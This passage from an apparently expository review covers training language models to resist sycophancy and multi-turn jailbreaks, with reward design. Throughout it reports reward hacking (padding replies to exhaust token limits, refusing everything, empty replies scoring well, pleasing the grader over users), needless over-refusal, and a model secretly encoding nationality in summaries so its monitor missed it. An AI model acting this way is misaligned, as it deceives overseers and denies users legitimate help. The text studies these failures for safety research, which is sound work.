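- Without position consistency, the measured difference between replies to opposing passages fell from 0.42 to 0.24.
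- Without the agreement penalty, the measure of agreeing and hedging rose from 0 to 0.29.
- Without factual correctness, agreement with the unpressured reply fell from 0.18 to 0.15.

These results show that the reward terms affect what they are meant to, but the measures closely resemble the rewards. The measure of agreement with the unpressured reply is also hard to interpret. A higher score is supposed to be better, but in the researchers' validation, artificial replies that ignored all pressure scored 0.001 and fully sycophantic ones scored 0.75.

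SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark, provides better evidence because it includes forms of pressure that were absent from the training. The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 before and after training. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell by 16 to 17 points for all five models. Llama 3.1's rate fell substantially, from 71.5% to 55.0%, but the model was still sycophantic more than half the time.

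Each training example was a single prompt containing the passage, the user's claim and the question, so the models never practised defending an answer they had already given. After training, they gave way 0 to 4 percentage points less often when the benchmark followed their answer with "Are you sure?" There was little room for improvement, because no model had given way more than 6.2% of the time before training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the training affects resistance to sustained pressure.

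A multi-turn version could recalculate *b* at every turn by removing the pressure from the conversation, keeping the evidence, and having the model answer again. This would estimate *g*ₜ without an answer key, but it would also preserve any mistake the model makes without pressure.

### Preferences from dialogue trees

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on conversations of several turns using a method they call persuasion-balanced training.

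1. Two small models answer a trivia question independently and then discuss it, for at most four turns in total.
2. At each turn, the program samples replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, to accept the other model's view or to resist it. Each reply starts a new branch of the conversation.
3. A branch ends when the models agree or reach the turn limit.
4. Each reply gets one point if its answer is correct, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it:

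*S*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *S*(*y*′), summed over the direct continuations *y*′.

5. The program compares alternative replies at the same point that give different answers, and prefers the one with the higher score.
6. The researchers reduce the number of examples of resistance, which are more common, to match the examples of acceptance. They then train on the preferred replies, and finally on the pairs with DPO.

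The score combines a reply's own correctness with its later effects, so a reply that only disagrees can score well if it keeps the discussion going until a correct answer appears. Taken literally, the formula can also favour needless disagreement. Accepting a correct answer ends the branch with one point, but refusing it earns two points if the other model gives the correct answer in two continuations. Also counting an agreed correct answer over the remaining turns would reduce this problem.

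The researchers compared balanced training with training only to resist or only to accept. The table shows averages over three runs with Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns come from a test in which half the conversations call for holding a correct answer and half for accepting a correction.

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after | Keeps correct answer | Accepts correction |
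|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The resist-only model adopted the least misinformation, and its accuracy barely changed when challenged. But it accepted only 13.7% of corrections, and its accuracy before the challenge had dropped by 29 points, partly because it learned to refuse to answer in some runs. The first two results don't reveal these problems. The model with balanced training resisted misinformation slightly less than the resist-only model but did much better on everything else.

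Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determines whether the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B switches answers. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from just the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. Choosing the more plausible answer works for trivia when the model's knowledge is good, but it works less well when the right answer depends on information the model couldn't have had, such as tonight's engineering works.

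### Later work on holding and updating

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on conversations containing three appeals to change an answer. Each turn supplied two preferences, one for a better reply to the appeal and one for the correct answer afterwards. One version learned only to resist misleading appeals, and another also learned to accept corrections. The table shows how often each version had changed its answer after the third appeal.

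| Training | General knowledge: misled | General knowledge: corrected | Safety questions: misled | Safety questions: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Both | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Training on both misleading and corrective appeals worked well on safety questions, but on general knowledge the model still usually accepted false claims. This is likely because both kinds of appeal used the same persuasion techniques and included a statement of what the correct answer "actually" was. The model had to tell them apart mainly from what it already knew, and before training it answered 72.0% of the safety questions correctly but only 37.4% of the general-knowledge ones.

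Ma, Zou and colleagues gave models a clearer basis for distinguishing pressure from evidence. After the first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer without support or supplied a reference note. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced unsupported changes of answer by 32.9 points, but also reduced justified corrections from the notes by 53.7 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to use the notes reduced unsupported changes by 26.4 points and slightly increased justified corrections.

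Joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave way before training, became more likely to do so on three of the four datasets. But the two behaviours do not always conflict, since training Llama 3.1 only to resist improved both on questions about obscure people and works.

The two behaviours conflict partly because they depend on some of the same parts of the model. Ma, Zou and colleagues found substantial overlap between the components involved in each. When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

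The training method may also matter. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained by imitation on anti-sycophancy data accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections, while models trained with its reinforcement-learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. In this test, the simulated user supplied the correct answer but said they weren't sure. A model that kept its own answer therefore wasn't necessarily ignoring good evidence, even though accepting the correction improved accuracy.

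None of these experiments compares a reward for every turn with a reward for the final answer. Tan and colleagues propose reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy at the end of a persuasive dialogue. If the dialogues included both misleading and corrective appeals, this reward would discourage stubbornness. But a model that abandoned a correct answer for several turns and then returned to it would still receive the full reward.

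## How each reward can be gamed

A reward based only on the end of a conversation gives full marks to a model that abandons a correct answer and returns to it just before the end. If training makes this pattern more common, the model is reward hacking, which means it scores well without doing what the developer wanted. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces the problem to compression. A reward reduces everything a developer cares about to a number, so a careful reply and a shortcut can get the same score, and training then tends to favour whichever is easier to produce. Outcome-level and turn-level rewards leave out different things, so models can exploit them with different shortcuts.

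### Refusing everything

If every training conversation is harmful, a model gets full marks for refusing everything. Only tests of over-refusal reveal the problem.

The usual remedy is to mix in harmless conversations, in which a refusal scores zero. When Ma and colleagues varied the proportions, a larger share of harmful conversations made the model more robust to manipulation written by people, but needless refusals rose sharply and answer quality fell sharply. A larger share of harmless conversations reduced needless refusals only slightly.

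Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose half the conversations are harmless and 1% of those sound dangerous. If the model refuses everything that sounds dangerous, its mistaken refusals lower its average reward by half a percentage point, but refusing still increases its reward overall if it prevents failures in more than 1% of harmful conversations. If two thirds of the conversations are harmless, the loss from mistaken refusals rises only to 0.67 points. If half are harmless but 30% of those sound dangerous, the loss is 15 points. The kind of harmless conversation therefore matters much more than the number. The TurnGate data follow this principle, since their harmless half shares technical vocabulary with the harmful half.

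### Stating a refusal and writing no reply

The rule that checks only the stated decision would let a model earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping, so Ma and colleagues also require a non-empty reply. A model that uses all its tokens on the assessment and decision therefore gets zero. A one-word reply would still meet this requirement, so a developer should also track how many refusals come with little or no text.

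The trained models still answer ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, which scores ordinary conversations from 1 to 10, training with the rule raised Llama's score from 5.61 to 5.86 and Qwen's from 7.33 to 7.36. These scores don't rule out empty refusals, because ordinary requests rarely call for a refusal.

The reply could also contradict the decision. Ma and colleagues argue that any such mismatch would lower the safe rate, which didn't fall. Their argument holds for a model that writes "refuse" and then complies, but a model that writes "comply" in a harmless conversation and then refuses would earn the reward without changing the safe rate.

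One of their experiments shows that training can weaken the link between a "comply" decision and a compliant reply. They forced the decision "comply" on models in harmful conversations. The untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer, and Llama trained with the rule was about as safe as when it made its own decision. This is good in a harmful conversation, but it means that "comply" no longer guarantees a helpful reply. A judge could read a sample of replies to harmless requests to check whether unhelpful replies follow "comply" there too.

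### Using up the length budget

Ma and colleagues report another shortcut that appears when a single token limit covers the whole conversation. The model learns to write long replies to the easy early turns until the limit cuts off the later, harder ones. This probably earns reward because an unanswered request produces no harmful text, so a judge that checks only for harm would rate the ending as safe. Warning signs are early replies that get longer during training and a rising share of rollouts that hit the limit.

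Their remedy is to cap each reply at 2,048 tokens. This doesn't fully work in their longest conversations, because the limit for the whole conversation was 12,288 tokens, exactly six full replies. A model that filled all six would have no tokens left for a seventh. The rule's requirement for a final reply covers this case, and a reward based on a judge needs the same requirement.

### Harmful replies before a safe ending

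A reward based only on the last reply does not penalize earlier harm, as in the medical conversations where an unsafe second reply preceded a safe third one. If the simulated user reacts to the model, complying with a harmful request early can even raise the reward, because a satisfied user may move on to something harmless. A developer can detect this by comparing the share of conversations that end safely with the share that contain no unsafe reply.

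*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, describes the same fault in agents. A session can succeed despite malformed output or repeated tool calls, and an outcome-only reward then reinforces them too. To fix this, the report uses one checker to decide whether the agent solved the task and a separate one to penalize the particular message that contains an error.

A safety equivalent of the method in *Intern-S2-Preview* would withhold credit from a harmful early reply even when the conversation ends well. Because this signal can only subtract, the model can't collect extra points from it. But a program can identify the errors in *Intern-S2-Preview* with certainty, while recognising a harmful reply takes a judge. If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies, the model's surest way to avoid penalties is to refuse.

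### Collecting points on easy turns

Summing turn-level rewards creates the opposite incentive. In the four-rollout example, the rewards for answering three harmless questions more than offset the penalty for complying with the harmful one. A model that influences the conversation can also produce more of whatever scores well.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained using GRPO, with a judge's score for each turn added to the outcome reward. After update 30, the turn score kept rising while the outcome score fell. The agent ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% when it was trained on outcomes alone. It had probably learned to overuse behaviour that the judge scored highly.

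The researchers then reduced the weight of the turn score to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agent averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 with outcomes alone. On precise cutting, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcomes alone. So turn scores can be useful early in training even if a model would later exploit them. However, the researchers chose the schedule after seeing when the hacking began, and the method needs an outcome reward reliable enough to use alone for the rest of training.

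### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models (PRMs) in mathematics. Suppose a PRM gives +0.8 to each of three planning steps and then −0.2, −0.6 and −0.3 to three faulty solution steps. The sum is 1.3. A model that stopped after the plan would get 2.4, and every further planning step would add 0.8. In the paper's experiments, models trained on sums learned to write plans without solving the problem.

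Their alternative gives a solution the score of its worst step. If *w* is the worst of *n* steps and *r*ₜ is the score of step *t*, the return of step *t* is

*G*ₜ = min(*r*ₜ, …, *r*ₙ) if *t* ≤ *w*, and 0 if *t* > *w*.

In the example, the first five steps get −0.6 and the last gets 0. The return can't grow with the length of the solution, so more planning steps no longer raise it. In practice, the program computes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights proportional to exp(−*r*ₜ/0.1). In this example, the worst step gets about 94% of the weight.

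The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests, using the best saved version of each model except in the row for sums.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5% | |
| Checked final answers | 48.3% | Stable |
| PRM scores, summed | About 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| PRM scores, minimum | 49.3% | Hacking at step 270 |
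| PRM scores, minimum, plus checked answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | Stable |

Taking the minimum delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. The model eventually gave irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones, and the PRM scored both highly. A minimum is vulnerable to this because a solution with no difficult steps has no bad steps to lower its score. Cheng and colleagues add that their PRM processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no more steps will follow.

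Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised accuracy for the two other models. The four-point gain in the table is less impressive than it looks because it comes mostly from AMC23, a test of 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose by about half a point.

The minimum also works well in the four-rollout example. A, B and C each contain at least one wrong choice and score −1, while D scores +1. The advantages are −0.58 for A, B and C and +1.73 for D. If every reply gets its rollout's advantage, training on this group favours answering at the first three turns and refusing at the fourth. Good early answers can't offset a harmful reply, so no penalty has to grow with the length of the conversation. If the developer thinks a needless refusal is less serious than harmful compliance, scoring it −0.5 ranks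 A above B and C.

If a conversation's reward is the minimum of its turn-level scores, only the worst reply counts. A model that has already given in to pressure can't raise its score by recovering, and three equally harmful replies score the same as one. The minimum therefore works better when a user is trying to extract information, which the model can't take back, than when a user is disputing a correct answer, where recovery is worth rewarding.

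### A PRM without human labels

A better reward model might also make hacking less likely, but accuracy in finding errors doesn't reliably show which model is better. Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' method to compare their unsupervised PRM with one trained on human labels, and found that the unsupervised PRM resisted hacking better. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with the human-labelled PRM. With the unsupervised PRM, training finished with no sign of hacking, and the model averaged 54.3% over three tests, compared with 52.6% when the reward came from checked answers.

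On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the human-labelled PRM ran for several hundred iterations before hacking began. The last version saved before hacking averaged 45.8%, compared with 47.3% for the model trained with the unsupervised PRM. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually led to hacking. The unsupervised PRM therefore has an advantage in these runs, but not a universal one, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not established its cause.

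The same experiments show that a remedy may not keep working when the reward model changes. Cheng and colleagues' PRM was also trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its minimum scores worked for about 270 steps. The two PRMs started from different base models, which may explain the difference. Adding checked answers for 10% of problems didn't fix training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Gadetsky and colleagues' human-labelled PRM either.

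### Satisfying the judge's surface preferences

A learned judge scores replies partly on features that usually accompany good ones. Wang and colleagues list length, politeness, formatting and agreement among the features that models learn to exaggerate. In safety training, the equivalent feature is the appearance of caution. A reply might open with a refusal and a warning and then supply what the user asked for, like the refusals in Anthropic's tests that described how to construct the item in question.

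Judging every turn gives the model more chances to find such errors, and a judge that sees only one exchange has less evidence to notice them. But an outcome-level judge has the same weakness, and it is the only source of reward. The clearest warning is a score that rises under the training judge but not under judges that weren't used in training. Replacing the judge may then help only until the model finds the new judge's errors. In the mathematical experiments, a more lasting fix was to include some rewards that don't depend on a learned judge. For safety, these could come from conversations with a known label, although the label covers only the decision, not the text of the reply.

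### Blocking too early

A monitor such as TurnGate must either block now or wait for more evidence. If the reward penalizes missing the decisive turn much more than blocking early, the monitor will learn to block on weak evidence.

Suppose a monitor knows that either the current turn or the next one is decisive. It earns 1 for an exact block and 1 for a correct pass, and it loses 0.25 for blocking one turn early and *M* for a miss. If *q* is the probability that the current turn is decisive, blocking now earns *q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) on average. Passing now and blocking at the next turn earns −*Mq* + 2(1 − *q*). Blocking is better when

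*q* > 2.25/(3.25 + *M*).

The monitor should block when it is at least 53% sure if *M* = 1, or at least 17% sure if *M* = 10. Raising *M* to prevent misses should therefore lead to more early blocks, which a developer may want if a miss would be very harmful.

Early blocking doesn't lower the safe rate, but evaluators can detect it by measuring how far before the decisive turn the model blocks and how often it blocks harmless conversations about the same topics. Raising the penalty for early blocks helps only if the labels mark the decisive turn correctly. TurnGate's reward already included such a penalty, yet early blocks became more common during reinforcement learning.

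### Why surveys disagree about which reward is easier to hack

Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) rates them as easier to hack than process reward models. The ratings conflict mainly because "outcome reward" covers both a check against a known answer and a learned model's score for a finished solution.

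Zheng and colleagues base their rating on ground-truth verification, but during training only a check against a known answer provides it. An outcome reward model learns from verified answers but then scores new solutions without checking them against known answers, so a convincing wrong answer can earn a high score. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) makes a better distinction, saying that rule-based outcome rewards reduce this kind of hacking while process rewards remain vulnerable to it.

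Zheng and colleagues also report that lengths in PRM800K vary more at the step level than at the solution level, with standard deviations of 71.7 and 50.6 tokens. They infer that step scores are noisier and so easier to exploit with filler. This is weak evidence, because variation in the length of existing solutions doesn't show what a model would learn from the scores.

Roitman's ranking is more plausible when a reward model only selects among finished solutions. An outcome reward model judges a wrong solution once, but a PRM can reject it for any faulty step. During training, however, the model can learn to exploit the PRM's errors. Suppose a model produces a solution that exploits such an error once in 10,000 attempts. In a set of 256 solutions, the chance of finding at least one is about 2.5%. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 512 solutions per update, so one would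 appear about every 20 updates, and the reward for each would make the next more likely.

A check against a known answer is therefore the hardest reward to fool with a wrong answer, but it can still be hacked because it ignores how the model reached the answer. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, which combined checked answers with doubled PRM scores, the checker accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. For learned reward models, how the training program combines scores may matter more than whether the scores cover steps or outcomes.

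Rewards based on checking answers have a good record, but that record doesn't favour either outcome-level or turn-level rewards for resistance to manipulation. There, the comparison is usually between a judge that scores how the conversation ends and a judge that scores each turn.

### Approving each step without passing later rewards back

Some shortcuts take several turns to set up. An assistant might steer a user towards questions that are easy to answer well, or say something early that makes a later harmful reply look acceptable to the judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls such a shortcut multi-step reward hacking when at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. An overseer may approve each step without noticing the plan.

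MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains each action only on its own score, as with *γ* = 0, so later rewards don't affect it. The score includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks of two steps each:

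- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for valid tests, and later for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
- **Loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't notice. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.

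Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards passed back to earlier steps. In a conversation, MONA would remove the incentive to make the user easier to satisfy later or to prepare an excuse for a later reply. It wouldn't stop an assistant from agreeing with a false belief to score well with a judge that favors agreement, since that takes only one turn. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a problem MONA can't solve. MONA also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current reply.

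MONA can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It earns less measured reward almost by definition, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. In a manipulative conversation, it would probably miss an early redirection whose value the judge doesn't foresee. The loss depends on how accurate the judge's forecasts are. In a simple grid game, the agent could do the task without counting later rewards when the forecasts were accurate, but with noisier forecasts it had to count rewards from more steps ahead. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was a more suitable remedy for the systems of the time.

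The overseer must also not learn how the action turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on how a frozen model completed it, the hidden use of nationality returned. Turn-level rewards based on sampled continuations have the same problem, because they reward any effect on the ending, including effects no one understands. A developer who wants MONA's protection has to rely instead on a judge's prediction of where a turn will lead.

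Training only the final reply also keeps later rewards from reaching earlier replies, and it needs no forecasts. But the padding that Ma and colleagues observed shows that the earlier replies can still go wrong.

### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, instead of learning any particular shortcut. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two. They then gave the models a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

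| Version of o3 | Breaks promise: grader rewards completion | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming tests, the model also tended increasingly to side with the grader over users or developers on questions of coding style. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against developers and no grader was involved, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general.

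Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues found that the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86. Allowing one kind of hacking in training may therefore make a model more inclined to please graders elsewhere.

These results matter for both rewards but don't favour either, because the o3 experiment compares stages of one training run, not turn-level with outcome-level scores. A model might learn more about its grader from turn-level rewards because they give it more verdicts. An outcome-level reward might instead lead the model to anticipate a single verdict over a long conversation. Running the same test on copies of one assistant, each trained with a different reward, would show whether either effect is large enough to matter.

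## Whether the learned resistance carries over

Training can include only a small sample of the ways users manipulate models. A model may learn to work out where a conversation is heading, or it may only learn to recognise the topics and techniques in its training data. In either case, it would score well on test conversations that resemble the training ones. To tell which it has learned, researchers change something between training and testing, such as the topic, the kind of manipulation, whether the user reacts to the model, or the length of the conversation. A model can handle one of these changes well and another badly.

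### New requests and new kinds of manipulation

Ma and colleagues tested their assistants, which were trained on the final reply only, on five sets of conversations. The AdvBench set applies the five kinds of manipulation used in training to held-out harmful requests. The HarmBench set applies the same kinds to requests from a different collection. The other three sets come from existing benchmarks and use kinds of manipulation absent from training. People wrote the conversations in the last one, MHJ. The table shows safe rates.

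| Test set | Llama, untrained | Llama, rule | Llama, judge | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rule | Qwen, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 54.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 49.2% | 97.1% | 90.1% |
| HarmBench | 62.5% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 52.5% | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| MultiBreak | 59.8% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 23.8% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| CoSafe | 84.9% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| MHJ (written by people) | 38.0% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 22.3% | 75.2% | 63.1% |

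The trained models had safe rates of 90.1% to 99.5% on new requests when the manipulation was familiar. They did about as well on MultiBreak and CoSafe, although the untrained models were already fairly safe on CoSafe. On the conversations written by people, safe rates were only 58.5% to 75.2%.

Comparing the trained models with untrained models given the same instructions isolates the effect of the reward and shows a larger difference. For Llama, training with the rule removed 97% of the failures on AdvBench but about 25% of those on MHJ. For Qwen, it removed 91% on AdvBench and 53% on MHJ. Much of what Llama learned therefore seems specific to automated manipulation.

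Even these figures may be too favourable, because the researchers replayed the human testers' messages from a script. The testers never saw the trained models' replies, so they couldn't try something else after a refusal.

Defences that don't use outcome-level rewards can also transfer poorly to human manipulation. X-Boundary, which trains a model to separate harmful from harmless content in its internal representations, made Llama safe in 97.9% of AdvBench conversations but only 52.0% of those from MHJ, a set of human-written jailbreaks.

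One comparison in the same experiment is weak evidence that crediting earlier replies, as *MTSA* does, could help. On Qwen, *MTSA* had a safe rate of 70.9% on MHJ, compared with 53.6% for ordinary DPO. The two methods were within four points on the other four sets, and about three quarters of *MTSA*'s advantage in the average came from MHJ's human-written conversations. *MTSA*'s greater strictness doesn't easily explain this, because it should also have raised the safe rate on AdvBench, where *MTSA* was slightly below DPO.

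The hint is weak, however. On Llama, the two methods were within half a point of each other on MHJ, and they trained on different pairs of replies. Training Qwen on the final reply with the rule also did at least as well as *MTSA*, at 75.2%. With 537 conversations, each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so it is uncertain which of the two did better.

Ma and colleagues also tested a form of manipulation that wasn't in training, in which someone other than the model writes the opening of its reply. Some programming interfaces allow this, though ordinary chat doesn't. When the opening was a forced decision to refuse followed by a few words of a harmful reply, the untrained models lost most of their safety. The trained Llama models held out much longer, but the trained Qwen models did only slightly better than the untrained ones. Yet Qwen had the higher safe rate on MHJ with the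 rule, so resistance to one new kind of manipulation doesn't predict resistance to another.

### New topics

Shen and colleagues tested transfer between topics by training their monitor, TurnGate, on chemistry conversations and testing it on cybersecurity ones, and vice versa. The table compares the full method with the supervised version that reinforcement learning started from. The score is F1, with partial credit for early blocks.

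| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised, weighted turn labels | With turn-level reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 0.671 | 0.745 |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 0.352 | 0.543 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 0.745 | 0.795 |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 0.390 | 0.578 |

Changing the topic lowered the full method's score by about 27% in both directions, and the supervised version's by about 48%. GPT-5.2, with no special training and a prompt to analyse the user's intentions, scored 0.435 on cybersecurity and 0.481 on chemistry. The supervised version scored lower than this on the unfamiliar topic. The full method scored higher on both topics.

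Reinforcement learning added only 0.05 to 0.07 on the familiar topic but about 0.19 on the unfamiliar one. Its main benefit may therefore be better transfer, which a test on familiar topics would mostly not show. But there was no outcome-only version to compare, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit depends on turn-level rewards.

The full monitor trained on cybersecurity improved partly by blocking more readily. It wrongly stopped 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 13.3% for the supervised version and 2.6% for a full monitor trained on chemistry. It still missed 41.2% of the harmful ones, while the monitor trained on chemistry missed 11.8%. A developer who uses such a monitor on a new topic should therefore expect it to miss more harmful conversations and stop more harmless ones.

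The monitor trained on both chemistry and cybersecurity scored 0.699 on the combined test set, lower than each monitor trained on a single topic scored on that topic. Shen and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of this gap, but a small model may also lose some accuracy on each topic when it has to cover more.

In further tests with live conversations, the monitor lowered the success rate of manipulation in 10 of 12 categories of harm from other benchmarks. It made no difference for economic harm or for malware and hacking. Shen and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures occur where the risks differ most from the training data. That is plausible for economic harm but hardly plausible for malware, since half of the training data concerned cybersecurity. Although the monitor had learned from GPT-5.2's replies, it also reduced successful manipulation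 of Gemini 3.1 Pro without further training.

### Users who adapt

Ma and colleagues trained and tested their assistants only with scripted users, and they list adaptive adversaries as an open limitation. To check whether repeated sampling could produce an unsafe reply by luck, they gave each model 104 direct harmful requests twelve times under different sampling settings. The trained models almost never decided to comply. But the requests stayed the same, so this test doesn't show what would happen if a user learned from each refusal.

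Shen and colleagues tested the TurnGate monitor against an automated adversary that chooses each message after seeing what the monitor let through, and goes back to try another route when the monitor blocks a reply. The adversary succeeded on 26% of harmful requests when it had five attempts at each, and on just under 68% when it had twenty-five.

If each set of five attempts had an independent 26% chance of success, the success rate after twenty-five attempts would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. The actual rate was lower, probably because some requests were much harder than others. Still, a developer who tested with only five attempts would greatly underestimate the risk from a persistent user. After twenty-five attempts, the monitor was also only modestly better than the best alternative, the intention-analysis prompt, which limited the adversary's success rate to about 77%.

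TurnGate had an advantage in this test because the adversary program had also generated the harmful conversations in TurnGate's training data. The adversary was adaptive, but TurnGate had been trained on its general approach. Against a different automated adversary, the monitor still reduced successful manipulation, but by less.

The monitor also had a disadvantage in the live test, where the adversary could use each block to learn what to avoid. In training, a block ends the conversation, so the monitor gets no examples of how users respond to being blocked. Training on conversations that continue after a block would cover this situation, but the developer would then have to decide how to reward the monitor for the later turns.

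### A bound for training on single exchanges

If resistance learned from single exchanges carries over well enough to longer conversations, a developer might not need multi-turn training. In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues study when training on single exchanges reduces the risk over a whole conversation, and they prove a bound on the expected number of unsafe replies in *T* turns.

Their argument works at the level of tokens. At any position in a reply, some possible next tokens would take it in an unsafe direction, and the model gives these a certain total probability, the unsafe probability. The bound depends on five quantities:

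- The *risk budget*, *B*, is the expected sum of the original model's unsafe probabilities over all the positions that the trained model reaches in its conversations.
- *Coverage*, *ρ*, is the share of this budget at positions that have a suitable match in the training data. A match is a position in a harmful training reply to a request with the same harmful intent.
- *Suppression*, *Δ*, measures how much training reduced the unsafe probability at those matches. The new probability is at most *e*^(−*Δ*) times the old one.
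- *Transfer slack*, *ε*, allows for differences between a position in the conversation and its match. It permits an unfavourable factor of up to *e*^*ε* for the original model and again for the trained one.
- *Leakage*, *L*, is the total increase in unsafe probability at positions without a suitable match.

Let *q* be the unsafe probability under the original model and *q*′ under the trained model. For a position *c* in the conversation and its match *m* in the training data,

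*q*′(*c*) ≤ *e*^*ε* *q*′(*m*) ≤ *e*^(*ε*−*Δ*) *q*(*m*) ≤ *e*^(2*ε*−*Δ*) *q*(*c*).

The first and last steps use the transfer slack, and the middle step uses suppression. Training therefore reduces the covered part of the budget to at most *e*^(2*ε*−*Δ*) of its original size. The uncovered part stays as it was, plus any leakage. Adding the two parts gives

expected unsafe replies ≤ [1 − *ρ*(1 − *e*^(2*ε*−*Δ*))]*B* + *L*.

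The last step also assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one of the unsafe tokens being counted.

For example, suppose coverage is 0.8, suppression is 3 and transfer slack is 0.5. Suppression cuts the unsafe probability at the training matches to about 5% of its old value. The slack raises this to 13.5% in the conversation itself. The covered part of the risk budget shrinks from 80% to 10.8% and the uncovered 20% remains, so the expected number of unsafe replies is at most about 31% of the budget, plus leakage.

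Stronger suppression alone can't bring this below 20%, because it doesn't affect the uncovered positions. If suppression is at most twice the transfer slack, the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction.

The baseline in this bound is a budget that evaluates the original model at positions the trained model reaches, not the original model's own risk. The two can differ because an adaptive user may lead the two models into different conversations. If the trained model's refusals make the user push harder, the original model might never have faced the same pressure. Li and colleagues therefore state that a reduction relative to the budget doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original.

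The budget can also be very large, because one unsafe reply may contain many risky positions. If the budget is 10 over a five-turn conversation, 31% of it gives a limit of 3.1 unsafe replies. That limit is of little practical use, and it does not usefully limit the chance of at least one unsafe reply. The bound mainly identifies the conditions training has to meet, and experiments are needed to test whether training meets them.

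### Results without multi-turn training

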